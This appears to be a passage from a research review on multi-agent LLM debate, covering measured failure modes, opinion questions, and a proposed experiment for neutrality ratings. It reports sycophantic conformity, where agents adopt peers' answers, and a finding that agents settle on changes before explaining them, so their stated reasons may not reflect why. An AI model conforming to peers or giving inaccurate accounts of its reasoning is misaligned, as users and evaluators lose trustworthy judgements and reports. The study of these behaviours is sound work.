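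Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three ways debate fails. One is sycophantic conformity, in which agents adopt their peers' most common answer. They report rates of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but this figure counts every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that gave that answer from the start. When they tested Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning, agents changed only 2 to 6% of their answers per round, yet the "sycophancy" rate was 94 to 97%.

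The level of agreement better measures the peers' effect. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of agents shared the team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. Peers therefore added about 8 percentage points of agreement, far less than one might infer from the 85.5% figure.

The second kind of failure is contextual fragility, in which reading the peers' text disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard after reading its peers' text. Unrelated text also lowered its accuracy, from 48.3% to 31.3%, so much of the damage may come from the longer prompt rather than persuasion. Qwen showed almost no such effect on the same questions, losing 6.9% of its correct answers in debate and 6.2% when working alone.

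Cutting answers off too early can look like the same problem. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's final-round answers were cut off before stating a choice. With 1,024 tokens, Ministral did 3.3 points worse in debate than when revising alone, compared with 26.3 points worse at the lower limit.

The remaining failure is consensus collapse, where at least one agent has the right answer but the vote goes to a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure it with the oracle gap, the percentage of questions that at least one agent got right minus the percentage that the vote got right. It reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, however, all three models had a larger gap after lone revision than after debate (41.7 against 24.3 points for Llama). A large gap can also come from lucky guesses rather than from knowledge that the vote wasted. If ten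 agents guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

Debate did better in some tests. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after lone revision, a difference of only three questions. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50% without it, but did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard. A single agent allowed to write at length sometimes used the fewest tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, it used 619 tokens and matched the 66.7% that the full team scored with lone revision, but it scored only 43.5% on GSM-Hard.

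### From right answers to opinions

Batra and colleagues extended the comparison between debate and lone reconsideration to questions that have no correct answer, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits. For Qwen3.5-9B, debate increased unanimity by 34 percentage points more than lone reconsideration did on public-policy questions and by 37 on moral trade-offs, compared with 20 on academic questions. The peers' reasons had more influence than their bare answers, accounting for 66 to 70% of the combined effect on questions about values in the three models tested.

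An agent may decide to change its answer before it explains why. When the researchers stopped Qwen right after it had read its peers' messages and forced it to answer, 65% of the changes it would later make were already in place, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. A rating test therefore can't rely on agents' accounts of why they changed their scores.

### A proposed test for neutrality ratings

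The following proposed design adapts the three conditions of Hao and colleagues to a neutrality score from 1 to 7. It would include a condition in which an agent re-scores the text alone, which was missing from the experiments by Song and colleagues.

The experimenter first chooses whose ratings to use as the reference, because this choice can decide the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge with two human panels that rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. For neutrality, the experimenter could average the ratings from each side of a controversy separately, as Stray and colleagues did, to see whether a debate moved scores towards one side.

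Five agents without role prompts each score every text and write a short reason. Unlike the multiple-choice experiment, the test keeps the texts on which they agree, since all five may share the same lean. From the same first score, each agent then rates the text again under three conditions:

1. It sees only its own score and reason, and repeats this in five separate calls.
2. It also sees the other agents' scores.
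3. It sees the other agents' scores and reasons.

The second and third conditions need repeated calls too, so that one unusual response doesn't pass for peer influence. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most reliable model gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of items from MT-Bench. On summaries, consistency varied with the criterion, so a judge's record on coherence is weak evidence of how consistently it would rate neutrality. Repeated calls can also be used to estimate what Sunkavalli calls dependability, which is how reproducible a score would be if the same judge scored the text a given number of times, though a dependable score can still be wrong.

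Counting changed scores would treat a move from 3 to 4 like a move from 3 to 7. A better measure comes from research on how people use advice, such as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). It estimates the share of the distance to the advice that someone moves. If $x_0$ is an agent's first score, $x_1$ its new score and $p$ the average of its peers' first scores, the estimate over all texts is

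$$w=\frac{\sum (x_1-x_0)(p-x_0)}{\sum (p-x_0)^2}.$$

The experimenter also calculates $w$ for the lone condition, where the agent never saw $p$. Subtracting the lone value removes the regression to the mean that could inflate Dietrich's IBC.

Suppose an agent gives an article 2 and its peers average 4. When it scores the article again, its scores average 2.5 if it doesn't see the peers' scores and 3 if it does. The values of $w$ are 0.25 without the peers' scores and 0.5 with them, so the peers caused only half of the apparent movement. Their influence reduces the agent's error from 1 to 0.5 if the human average is 3.5, but increases it from 0.5 to 1 if the human average is 2.

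The group's average needs its own comparison because it can get worse even as the individual scores improve, if high and low errors stop canceling out. The main results would therefore be the RMSE and Spearman correlation of the group's average in each condition.

Agreement among the agents would not count as success. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a rubric that five judges had applied differently. The judges then agreed more with one another on a set of summaries, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

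A human benchmark would show how much room for improvement there is. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared each model judge's ratings and a held-out person's ratings with the same average of two other raters. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. He and colleagues recommend making such comparisons separately for items people agree on and items they don't.

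If the peers' scores help but their reasons add nothing, the experimenter could average the first scores and skip the discussion. If the reasons bring the group's average closer to the human ratings than having each agent re-score alone does, the discussion has helped, and the experimenter can then test whether an independent panel of the same cost would do as well.
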